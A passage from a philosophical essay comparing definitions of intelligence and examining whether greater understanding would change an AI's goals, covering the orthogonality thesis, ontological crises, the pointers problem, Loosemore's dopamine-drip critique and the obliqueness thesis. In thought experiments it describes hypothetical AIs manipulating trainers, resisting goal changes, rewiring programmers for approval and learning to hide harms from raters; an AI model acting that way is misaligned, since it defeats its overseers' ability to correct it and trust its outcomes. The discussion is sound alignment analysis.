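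Yudkowsky's definition divides by resources, so a large inheritance does not make the heir more intelligent. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, adopts the same rule. The inheritance does not make the heir less intelligent either, because the rule counts the resources the heir needs for a task, not the resources the heir owns. Someone who could solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million.

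A commenter proposed a harder case, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein could, and the password takes up hardly any memory. Money is also useful in many domains, so requiring breadth doesn't exclude the idiot either. Averaging over environments does, because the password is useless in nearly all of them. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a simpler rule that also works here, which is to judge something by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

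A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* suspected that the optimisation definition describes power, and that people apply it to intelligence by deciding beforehand that money and nuclear warheads don't count. The commenter is partly right, because supporters of the definition have to separate an agent's own advantages from those of its circumstances, and they seem to rely on the ordinary concept of intelligence to do so. The meaning definition doesn't have this problem, because inheriting money gives an agent no new concepts.

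The stock market is a stranger case, since it has no owner whose intelligence we could be measuring. Suppose a contract that pays $100 if a company's shares end the month above $50 is trading at $30. If we ignore interest and the traders' attitude to risk, that price implies a probability of about 30 per cent. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading, which moves the price. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern compares the market to evolution. In both, a slow and wasteful process (bankruptcy or death) constrains faster ones that may be misguided, such as a company's planning or an animal's learning.

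Under the optimisation definition, the market is therefore an excellent predictor in a narrow domain. It is less clear that the market steers towards anything, because buyers and sellers want opposite things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky asks how smart a whole human economy is and warns against using its own prices to find out, because stupid hedge funds would produce stupid valuations.

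Under the meaning definition, the answer depends on whether the traders' signs also belong to the market. An option on a share index is a sign about the index, which is itself a sign about companies. The exchange's computers store the option's price much as the thermostat's wires store a code. But only the traders connect the price with factories and customers, and only they lose money when the price is wrong. Most people who say that "the market thinks" a company will fail would probably agree that the traders do the thinking.

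### Deep Blue and a contented scholar

Under the optimisation definition, Deep Blue is narrow, but narrowness is a matter of degree. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts Deep Blue with AlphaGo. A variant of AlphaGo broke records in both chess and Go, and the same algorithm also did very well at Atari video games. It was more general than Deep Blue, though it still couldn't fetch milk from the shop.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that chess programs are narrow by almost any plausible standard, but deny that there is a neutral way to turn breadth into a single number. People also achieve their goals in only a small range of places, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the Earth's crust. They say that a dolphin would be unfair to blame us for being clumsy in the sea, and that we risk treating AI systems just as unfairly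 when we test them in environments that don't suit them. They recommend treating general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, without expecting everything to fit on one scale.

Under the meaning definition, the source of Deep Blue's judgements matters most. It searched through moves by itself, but people had tuned the scores it gave to positions, and Sutton notes that it had no way to check them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scores, so it did more to create its own signs, though both programs remained within one game. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* expresses the common view that machines mastered chess without "understanding". The optimisation definition ranks the two programs similarly, because Yudkowsky gives a system less credit the more work its designers have already put into it.

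Conversely, a person who understands a great deal but wants very little can score low on optimisation power. A retired scholar may know physics, law and six languages but want only to sit quietly in the garden. If half of all possible days would satisfy her completely, her best day is worth 1 bit. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made the same point with an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its search for any sign that the coin survived.

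Nobody would call the scholar unintelligent, so the definition must concern what she could do rather than what she does. Yudkowsky seems to have this in mind, since *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* says that a system shouldn't score highly if it couldn't make a simple cart even with hands and the wish to make one. This reading counts the scholar as intelligent, because she would be a formidable lawyer if she took an interest, but it also makes intelligence harder to observe. One reader asked whether Deep Blue would still be intelligent if nobody moved the pieces for it. Another asked how anyone could then tell it from an inert metal box, and a third claimed to live near a tree that was excellent at chess but couldn't communicate.

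The structural intelligence thesis gives the right answer about the scholar immediately, because she has as many levels of signs in the garden as in a courtroom. Foundational meaning fits her less well, because if information means something to people only when it affects their goals and plans, most of what she reads means little to her. Gershenson's definition depends on increasing satisfaction, so he would have to explain how someone who is already satisfied could qualify. He could also refer to what she would do if she wanted more, but then both definitions would need the same amendment.

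### The Chinese room

Searle devised the Chinese room in 1980 to separate behaviour from meaning. He imagines himself answering written questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. He looks up the shapes of the characters in an English rule book and copies out the shapes it prescribes, which form excellent answers. A computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

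The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Supporters can reply that his brain would then be running two minds, and that the English-speaking one can't tell us whether the other understands Chinese. This seems a fair answer, since Searle's argument assumes that he would notice any understanding that went on inside him, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese.

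Under the optimisation definition, the room is as capable as its answers show, though extremely slow. If a processor running a billion steps a second answered a question in one second, Searle, at one step a second, would need about 32 years. This slowness counts heavily against the room in Yudkowsky's measure, but a faster machine with the same rules would not have this problem, and Searle would say that it understood no more than he did.

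The meaning definition gives more than one answer. Villarreal allows codes to exist in metal strips and wires, so the rule book's codes should count too, and the room may contain many levels of signs. It is still unclear whether the room created any of them. Thórisson and Talevi's theory leads to a different result. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. Searle copies out a reply that expresses alarm, but he doesn't leave. The note's semantic meaning may be somewhere in the system, but the system has not predicted anything about its own safety or formed a plan to leave. A robot with the same rules, a smoke detector and a goal of staying intact could do both.

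### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass a test of conversation just by looking up replies. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

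A common reply is that such a table could not physically exist. If the judge sends ten messages, each chosen from a trillion sensible ones, the table must cover 10^120 possible sequences, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block answered that a merely conceivable exception is enough to refute his target, the view that intelligence is a capacity for sensible behaviour. His answer is persuasive if we want to know what the everyday word means. It is less persuasive if we want a replacement concept in Carnap's sense, much as an imagined sea creature that couldn't exist would give zoologists no reason to redefine "fish".

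Legg and Hutter would accept the table as intelligent and Yudkowsky would not, because only he counts resources. The meaning definition also excludes it, because the table pairs whole conversations with replies and builds nothing out of the words inside them. The two reasons for excluding the table are related, since extra levels of signs make such a table unnecessary.

A table of perfect replies for noughts and crosses would fit easily on a phone, because the game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that we can regard such a player as hard-coded, which makes it a poor comparison even for a habit that an animal learns from rewards. The physical objection doesn't apply to a table this small, and the table is quite efficient, so supporters of the optimisation definition have to rely on its lack of breadth.

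### The intentional stance

All these verdicts require a way to tell whether something has a goal. Dennett proposed that whether it has one depends partly on how an observer approaches it. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could study the electricity in its circuits or read its program, but it is much quicker to assume that it wants to win and look for its best move. In this approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, we work out what a thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

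McCarthy's definition of intelligence mentions goals without saying what has them. Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton* that Sutton addressed this in 2016 by defining a goal-seeking system as one that we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident understands a thermostat best as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. By Sutton's definition, the thermostat therefore has a goal for the resident but not for the technician. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can measure a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, only relative to a frame of reference.

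A stricter test, suggested by James's frog, is whether a system tries other means to its end when one fails. If someone leaves a window open in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on and never tries anything else. It has a fixed end but only one means, so it is closer to the bubble than to the frog.

We may be able to treat meaning in the same way as goals, because the intentional stance also attributes beliefs, and beliefs are about something. A resident who says that the thermostat "thinks it's cold" because the sun never reaches that wall has given its state a meaning and allowed that it could be wrong. By this standard the Chinese room understands Chinese, since treating it as a Chinese speaker is by far the best way to predict its answers.

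Searle would object that this is only "as-if" meaning. If a thermostat's states have meaning because a person finds it useful to interpret them, the person's thoughts must already mean something, and they can't get all their meaning from another interpreter. Dennett denies that people have any deeper kind of meaning. In his view, the patterns that the stance picks out are real, and someone who ignored them would miss predictions that others can make. They disagree about whether there is anything more to explain in our own case, and no test of behaviour would settle that.

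Block's table shows a more practical limit of the intentional stance. From outside, the stance works exactly as well for the table as for a person who gives the same replies, so it can't explain why anyone would hesitate over the table. Explaining that requires looking at how the replies are produced. The stance is also little help in deciding whether anything matters to the thermostat. A resident may say that it "wants" the room warm without supposing that it minds the cold. Appealing to the stance therefore works fairly well for semantic meaning and rather poorly for foundational meaning.

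### Which definition fits ordinary use

By Carnap's test of similarity, a definition of intelligence should mostly agree with what people already call intelligent. The entries below for ordinary use are guesses, not survey results.

| Case | Ordinary use | Optimisation definition | Meaning definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold wand | Not intelligent | Not intelligent, because it has no breadth | Not intelligent |
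| Natural selection | Intelligent only as a metaphor | Powerful but very inefficient | Unclear if genes count as its signs |
| Rich heir | No cleverer for the money | The same, after dividing by resources | The same |
| Stock market | Unclear | Good at prediction in one domain | Unclear whose signs they are |
| Deep Blue | Brilliant at chess only | Narrow | Low, since people tuned its scores |
| Contented scholar | Intelligent | Intelligent, judged by what she could do | Intelligent, judged by levels of signs |
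| Chinese room | Opinions differ | Capable but slow | Supporters would differ |
| Block's table | Probably not intelligent | Yes for Legg and Hutter, no for Yudkowsky | Not intelligent |

The meaning definition fits the wand, the heir and the scholar without adjustment, but the optimisation definition needs breadth, efficiency and a clause about what someone could do if they wanted to. Yudkowsky had good reasons, independent of these cases, for including breadth and efficiency. The meaning definition has more trouble with natural selection, the market and the Chinese room, where it is hard to say which signs belong to whom.

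The ordinary use of "intelligence" also changes over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to McCarthy that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. People once regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect and thought less of it after machines achieved it. This slightly supports the meaning definition, because it suggests that people wanted something besides success all along.

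*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, recommends giving success at tasks a slightly larger role because this is closer to how we speak of animals and human experts. For example, we call a crow clever when it works out how to open a latch, without first asking what the latch means to it.

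## Whether greater understanding would change a system's goals

A crow that opens a latch to get food wants the food both before and after it solves the problem. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that far greater intelligence could work the same way. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", which means that a possible agent could pair almost any final goal with "more or less any level of intelligence". If intelligence and final goals were the perpendicular axes of a graph, almost every point would represent a possible agent, including an extremely intelligent one that only wanted to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

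### What the thesis claims

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Its online text concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too unwieldy to use. For example, an agent that needed five years each time it checked its goal would never get anything done. Armstrong excludes such goals and claims that highly intelligent agents could have almost any other. Lower levels of intelligence need no separate argument, because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

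The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as anyone would, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent and might be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality in the same way. There may be moral facts that would motivate anybody who fully understood them, but a machine could still plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them.

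Under the meaning definition, a machine that couldn't give meaning would be less intelligent, and Bostrom would have to restate his orthogonality thesis. His own definition keeps people from assuming that intelligence includes wisdom, but it doesn't make the thesis true, because it leaves open whether a system could become very good at predicting and planning while its final goal stayed the same.

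Armstrong suggests replacing "intelligent" with "efficient" to see how much of our intuition comes from the word. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would end up doing the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

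### Possible in principle or likely in practice

Bostrom words his thesis as a claim about what is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice. But in the same paper he says that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about likelihood, which the thesis doesn't support.

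Readers often confuse the claim that something is theoretically possible with the claim that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In one critic's small online poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the second. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

Armstrong's argument for possibility starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. An agent of this kind can have any utility function. Suppose it has goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve G. If it could succeed, then an efficient machine with goal G is possible, whether or not anybody ever builds one. Someone who denies that such a machine is possible for every goal has to name a goal for which every attempt would fail, even if a whole society worked on it for a million years, and this is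 hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips.

The people who build machines will have goals of their own and will try to prevent what Armstrong calls convergence, in which the machines actually built all end up with one of a few goals. Bostrom adds that a machine would usually resist such a change to its goals too, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

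Yudkowsky defends a stronger form of the thesis, that wanting something strange adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get it. If an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble finding ways to make a great many, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. This is convincing about the planning, but the people in the example already have human curiosity and education, so it doesn't show that a mind that had only ever wanted paperclips would have learned to plan so well.

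*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines other challenges to the thesis, including those from self-referential goals, physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motives. Villarreal's more basic objection concerns what it takes to have a goal at all.

### The argument from signs

Villarreal complains that Bostrom never explains clearly what a final goal is. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) says much the same of Bostrom's later book, and supplies a definition: a final goal is one that an agent fundamentally aims at, and everything else it does serves that goal. For Villarreal, a goal is an idea stored inside the agent. The semiotic essay then argues roughly as follows:

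1. An agent can have a final goal only if it represents that goal and can tell it apart from other outcomes.
2. A representation gets its meaning from its relations to the agent's other signs.
3. An agent that learns more acquires new signs and new relations between them.
4. Learning therefore changes what the goal means, so an agent can't become much more intelligent and keep the same final goal.

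Villarreal also concludes that goals grow more complex as intelligence increases, so a very intelligent agent with a very simple goal is impossible.

In the essay's example, programmers train an agent to fetch a piece of yellow cheese in a video-game maze, then stop the training and put the agent in a maze where the cheese is white. Such agents often head for yellow objects instead of cheese-shaped ones. In Villarreal's terms, the agent has connected a sign for moving towards yellow with a sign for a higher score, and this connection has become its final goal.

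Suppose a superintelligent agent is in the maze with the white cheese and still wants the yellow kind. It works out that the maze is a game people run on a computer, and that it could get its cheese by manipulating them into recreating the old maze. The goal, which for the simple agent was a patch of colour somewhere nearby, now involves computers and game designers, and the cheese has turned out to be data.

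The maze with the white cheese does not show that learning changes a goal, because the agent had stopped learning before it entered that maze. Its behaviour in the old mazes fit either a goal of reaching cheese or a goal of reaching yellow things, and the new maze showed its trainers which one they had taught it. The superintelligent agent is the better test, but it exists only in a thought experiment.

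#### Whether the steps hold

The claim that a goal has to be represented fits agents that plan, but it fits others less well. A bacterium, for example, needs sugar without having any sign for it. One reader objected that an agent needn't have one ideal state of the world in mind, because a utility function only gives each outcome a number. Villarreal answered that the agent still has to distinguish the outcomes it is comparing. This is reasonable, but it requires very little, since by Villarreal's own account a paperclip maker would only need to tell "more paperclips than before" from "the same number or fewer".

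The claim that meaning comes from relations to other signs is harder to accept without limits. If every relation counts, then a cook who learns that a guest is allergic to cheese no longer means the same thing by "cheese", and nobody could keep the same goal for long. Some relations must matter more than others, and the obvious candidates are those that determine what counts as cheese. Discovering that some cheese is white affects this, at least for someone who had used colour as a test, but learning about the guest's allergy does not.

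Learning changes the relations between signs, but it may leave the ranking of outcomes intact. The reader who brought up utility functions also made this point, and the superintelligent agent illustrates it. The agent ranks getting the yellow cheese above not getting it both before and after its discoveries, though its plan has grown. Villarreal counts the recreated maze as part of the final goal, but the agent wants that maze only as a way to get the cheese, and Bostrom never denied that an agent changes its means as it learns.

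Another reply is that an observer can describe the goal from outside. The clever agent has a much richer idea of cheese than the simple one, but an observer trying to predict them would say that both want the yellow cheese. Villarreal answered that the observer's description is only another set of signs with its own associations. That is true, but it doesn't help the argument much, because an observer who knows that a machine wants paperclips can still predict what it will do with the local steel, however subtle its idea of a paperclip has become.

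The argument therefore works only when new knowledge raises a question that the old goal didn't settle.

The same reader also asked Villarreal in which direction intelligence would push a system's goals, such as towards more or less kindness. Villarreal could not name one, but expected agents of similar intelligence in similar surroundings to have similar goals. Villarreal argued that an AI that learns language from people also learns what they think one ought to do, so in a society that cared deeply about sorting pebbles, it would probably come to care about pebbles. This argument about likelihood has some force, since a machine that learned from human writing should share more of our associations than one that didn't. It shows less about what the machine would want, because a con artist can know very well what other people think one ought to do without wanting to do it.

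### When the world-model changes

Long before Villarreal wrote, AI alignment researchers had studied the cases where the argument does hold. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its ontology, which is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined. It then has to translate the goal into the terms of the new model before it can plan.

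Suppose an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function measures temperature by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly separate objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. It isn't obvious how the agent should now calculate its utility.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI does this by maximising the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since we build machines to change the world, and a reward signal only stands in for the changes we want. AIXI also reveals a gap in Armstrong's argument, because an agent that only maximises its reward signal never has to translate its goal, so its success doesn't show that a goal about paperclips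 would survive every change of world-model.

In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, which raises the question of where it should now stand.

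The method is to match places in the new corridor with places in the old one, and to allow for uncertain matches. The new value of a place is then an average of the old values:

new value of a place = sum over the old places of (probability of the match × old value)

With a good match, we can use either model to make the other's predictions. If we translate a position from the new corridor into the old one, predict what a step to the right would do there, and translate the answer back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. De Blanc wrote a program that started with random matches and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total disagreement. The first two columns below give the best result of ten runs, with the probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same matches to a different goal, standing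 in the third place of the old corridor.

| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent wanted the right-hand end, everything works out. It should stand in the fifth place, as most people would have guessed.

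The other goal is more troublesome. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" were the same spot, so the agent never had to choose between them. In the new corridor they are different spots. The program ranks the one next to the end higher and gives the other half credit, but nothing in the old goal justifies this. An agent that had always thought of its spot as "third from the left" would have good reason to object to this ranking.

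The sound part of the semiotic argument is that what a goal means depends on the agent's other concepts, and that learning can split one goal into several that used to coincide. But none of this pushes the agent towards a wiser or more complex goal. Two equally intelligent agents could start with the same goal, translate it into new concepts by different rules and end up wanting different things. This supports Bostrom's view that intelligence alone doesn't determine what an agent wants. In a footnote, Bostrom cites de Blanc for a reason why an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new ontology.

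It is hard to say how often such splits would matter. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. But many everyday concepts survive a change of theory. Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they adopted quantum mechanics, and a paperclip maker that learned quantum physics would still find bent pieces of wire. It would have trouble deciding whether unusual cases count, such as a simulated paperclip or one only a few atoms thick. If it could fill a galaxy with either kind, those cases might matter more than all the ordinary ones.

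### Goals that point at things in a model

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal, whereas John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes what happens when one agent tries to serve the goals of another. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. A person's values therefore take their inputs from that person's model of the world. Yet people want the things themselves and not just the belief that they have them. If you want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, a convincing forged postcard would not give you what you want, even if you never found out it was fake.

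Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. Ghosts don't exist, so it's unclear what an AI should do for this person. If it adopts the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own better model, "ghost" doesn't refer to anything and the goal has nothing to apply to.

Wentworth gives a darker example, in which an AI learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely appears in the news. People notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and they rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned what affects people's estimates of how good a world is, but they wanted it to care about how good the world really is.

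Some goals could survive translation into a much more advanced model of the world, because the concepts they depend on refer to real patterns. For example, anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, and an alien with a very different model of the world could discover this too. A goal about trees could therefore survive the translation. A goal about ghosts could not, because the concept of a ghost doesn't refer to a real pattern.

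Abram Demski replied that we shouldn't look for one general method of matching the concepts in two models. People have already valued things that turned out not to exist, and an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may give up the old ceremonies, or may keep them to honour the dead. The right translation depends on which the person would endorse after thinking about it. This seems the better approach for an AI that serves people, but an AI can't use it to translate its own goals unless it already has a preference about how to do so.

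Wentworth and de Blanc both assume that an agent's values form a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the values of living things don't form one. Organisms evolved their ways of telling good from bad at different times, and different situations trigger different ones. Most of them are implicit, so nobody could write them down as a single formula. The paper also argues that effective intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, and that relevance presupposes values.

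If this is right, goals and meaning depend on each other. This circularity isn't a problem, since an organism can begin with a few crude needs and refine both together. But a fixed goal attached to a growing intellect then seems a less natural description of animals. The argument shows less about machines, because a designer may be able to start with a formula even though evolution never did. The claim that a single formula is impossible also seems too strong, since even extremely complicated values that depend heavily on the situation can be expressible as a function.

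### Understanding what a goal is

Some people think a system could abandon its goal by understanding what goals are. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a mind able to generalise at all would form the concepts "goal" and "good", and then see that nothing forces it to pursue one particular goal. On this view, doing everything for the sake of a single thing is the behaviour of "an idiotic fanatic, not of an intelligent being".

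Others asked what would guide such a mind when it chose between goals. The commenter answered that many things might. For example, a person may do something just because someone they trust says it is good. They need no other aim than "something good", even though, for all they know, the good thing could turn out to be paperclips.

This is a fair description of how people often behave, but trusting a person and wanting to do good are motives too. A mind with no motives could list every possible goal but would have no reason to pick one. Understanding a concept also doesn't usually remove what it describes. A doctor who knows exactly how hunger works still gets hungry. The commenter might reply that the doctor can at least decide to fast. Anyone with several goals can do that by setting one against another, but a machine with only one goal has nothing to set against it. The answer then depends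 on whether a highly intelligent machine could have only one goal, which the concept of a goal doesn't settle.

An AI may also be able to take up different goals without being able to question them. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between being able to build an AI for any chosen goal and being able to build a single AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. The second requires a clean separation between the AI's model of the world, its planner and its rewards, which, as the title suggests, is expensive. Such an AI would switch goals because someone gave it a new one, without having to find anything wrong with the old one.

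### Loosemore and the genie

A related claim is that a superintelligent machine could not misunderstand what we asked it to do. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticises stories in which people tell an AI to maximise human happiness and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In a similar story by Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, and it later fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore objects that the machine in these stories is clever enough to defeat the whole human race but too stupid to know that nobody meant a drip. If a person seriously proposed the drip, we would question their sanity.

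Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes. Its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, some of its knowledge will be out of date, and it sometimes has to stop reasoning before it has finished. When its programmers protest about the drip, their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. If it carried on regardless, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He predicts that a machine built on it would soon notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints shaped each decision and no single one could override the rest. Human minds already work this way, so about seven billion examples of the safer design exist, but none of the other.

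He also blames the optimisation definition. In his view, Legg and Hutter replaced the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one under which an obsessive machine counts as intelligent, although ordinary speakers would say it had lost its mind.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have a well-known reply: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." A superintelligent genie would understand that nobody wanted the drip, but that understanding is part of its model of the world, and it acts on whatever its programmers put into its utility function. You can likewise understand exactly what a salesman wants you to do without wanting to do it. The programmers also have to write the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what they mean, and they can't ask the future superintelligence how to write it.

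*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a comment on Loosemore's paper, explains that the argument about mistakes fails because the machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still never doubt its goal. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded sample as closely as possible. When the programmers protest, the machine learns that they object, but this gives it no reason to reject the drip, which does produce the right chemistry. This answers the charge of contradiction, because admitting to mistakes about facts doesn't commit the machine to thinking that its goal is a mistake.

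Loosemore's supporters also have a good answer. If the goal is the sentence "be friendly to people", the machine has to learn what the sentence means, as it learns everything else. They see no reason to design a machine that keeps improving its knowledge of the world but can't use that knowledge to interpret its goals. The builders would only need to make the machine understand English and obey the sentence, and it could fill in the details later. AI companies have since trained models partly on the models' own reading of written principles, so such a design is plausible. Opponents reply that builders who manage this have already done the difficult part, which is making the machine care about what they mean.

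The two sides are partly describing different machines. One kind of machine treats the words "make people happy" as evidence of what its programmers want. It can misread them, and greater understanding will correct its reading. The other kind treats the formula in its memory as the goal itself, so it has nothing to misread, and greater understanding will only help it install the dopamine drips faster. Loosemore is right that the first kind would not behave like the nanny, but he hasn't shown that intelligence turns the second kind into the first.

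Even the first kind needs care. Yudkowsky worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with the programmers first would rewire them before asking. His question is sensible, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a machine whose goal is approval itself can ask, be told "no", and then look for a way to change the answer. The builders would have to make it care about what the approval indicates, which is Wentworth's pointers problem again.

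### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. On this view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. The thesis lies between two views that Taylor rejects. The strong orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are basically independent, while what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

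One argument that greater understanding would change a system's goals is that it would make them more consistent. Simple agents can't perform the calculations that maximising a utility function requires, so their preferences tend to be muddled, like those of the person whose preferences among three fruits ran in a circle. Someone who thinks harder will notice that this costs them money and give up one of the preferences. That choice adds something new rather than only tidying up their goals, because nothing in the three original preferences determines which of them should go.

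Taylor also argues that people with different beliefs and values can make the same choices. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance of rain. If she carries an umbrella, she gains 6 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, so on average she gains 6 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0.75 and takes it. Ben thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance of rain, but he gains only 2 from having an umbrella in the rain. His average gain is 2 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 0.5, so he takes one too. Ben's odds of rain are three times Ann's, and his gain from an umbrella in the rain is a third of hers. These differences cancel out, so Ann and Ben will agree about every choice of this kind. They will still agree after seeing a weather forecast, because it multiplies both their odds by the same number.

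If we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its choices, it is hard to insist that intelligence changes only the beliefs. This is a useful warning to anyone who tries to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour. It is weaker as an argument about what happens inside an agent, because Ann and Ben might each know how likely they think rain is and how much they dislike getting wet, and we could ask them.

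A third argument concerns ontological change, or change in an agent's model of the world. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic models, and an agent's goals are easiest to state in terms of its model. Taylor suggests that paperclips seem a natural thing to want at roughly the human level of intelligence but an increasingly awkward category above it. De Blanc's method for translating goals into a new model doesn't satisfy Taylor, who expects any translation to distort the old goal somewhat. A reader replied that not having found a good method yet is only weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor agreed to reconsider if somebody found one.

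The obliqueness thesis does not specify how much goals would change. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers. Obliqueness fits what we know of people better than either extreme does. Many people have changed their minds about animals or distant strangers after thinking about them, yet equally thoughtful people still disagree. Whether the thesis applies to machines depends on how people build them. A designer who managed to keep a machine's utility function separate from everything it learned would have built an exception, though Taylor doubts that the separation would last in a very capable system.

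If Taylor is right, an AGI would probably not keep exactly the goals it started with, which is a problem for anyone hoping to fix those goals in advance. Taylor's view also gives no reason to expect that the new goals would suit us.

### Selection pressure

A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), tries to explain where goals would move. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that strange minds are possible, but denies that a machine that reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay tied to a "semantically thin" goal that training happened to give it, such as making paperclips. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, also appealed to evolution.

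The essay claims that a simple goal takes continual work to keep. As a machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating between that understanding and a rough human category such as bent wire. Competitors whose only goal is to become more capable don't have to do this work, and in the long run they would win. Gathering resources and improving one's own intelligence would then become ends rather than means. The essay uses human beings as evidence. Evolution gave us a desire for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and in a mind with general intelligence these developed into mathematics and space rockets.

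However, translation may use very few resources. Suppose one machine doubles its resources every year, and a rival grows in the same way except that it uses 0.1 per cent of its resources to work out what counts as a paperclip. The rival's resources grow by a factor of 1.999 a year instead of 2, so after a century it still has about 95 per cent as much as the other machine. It would fall seriously behind only over many centuries, or if translation used a much larger share of its resources.

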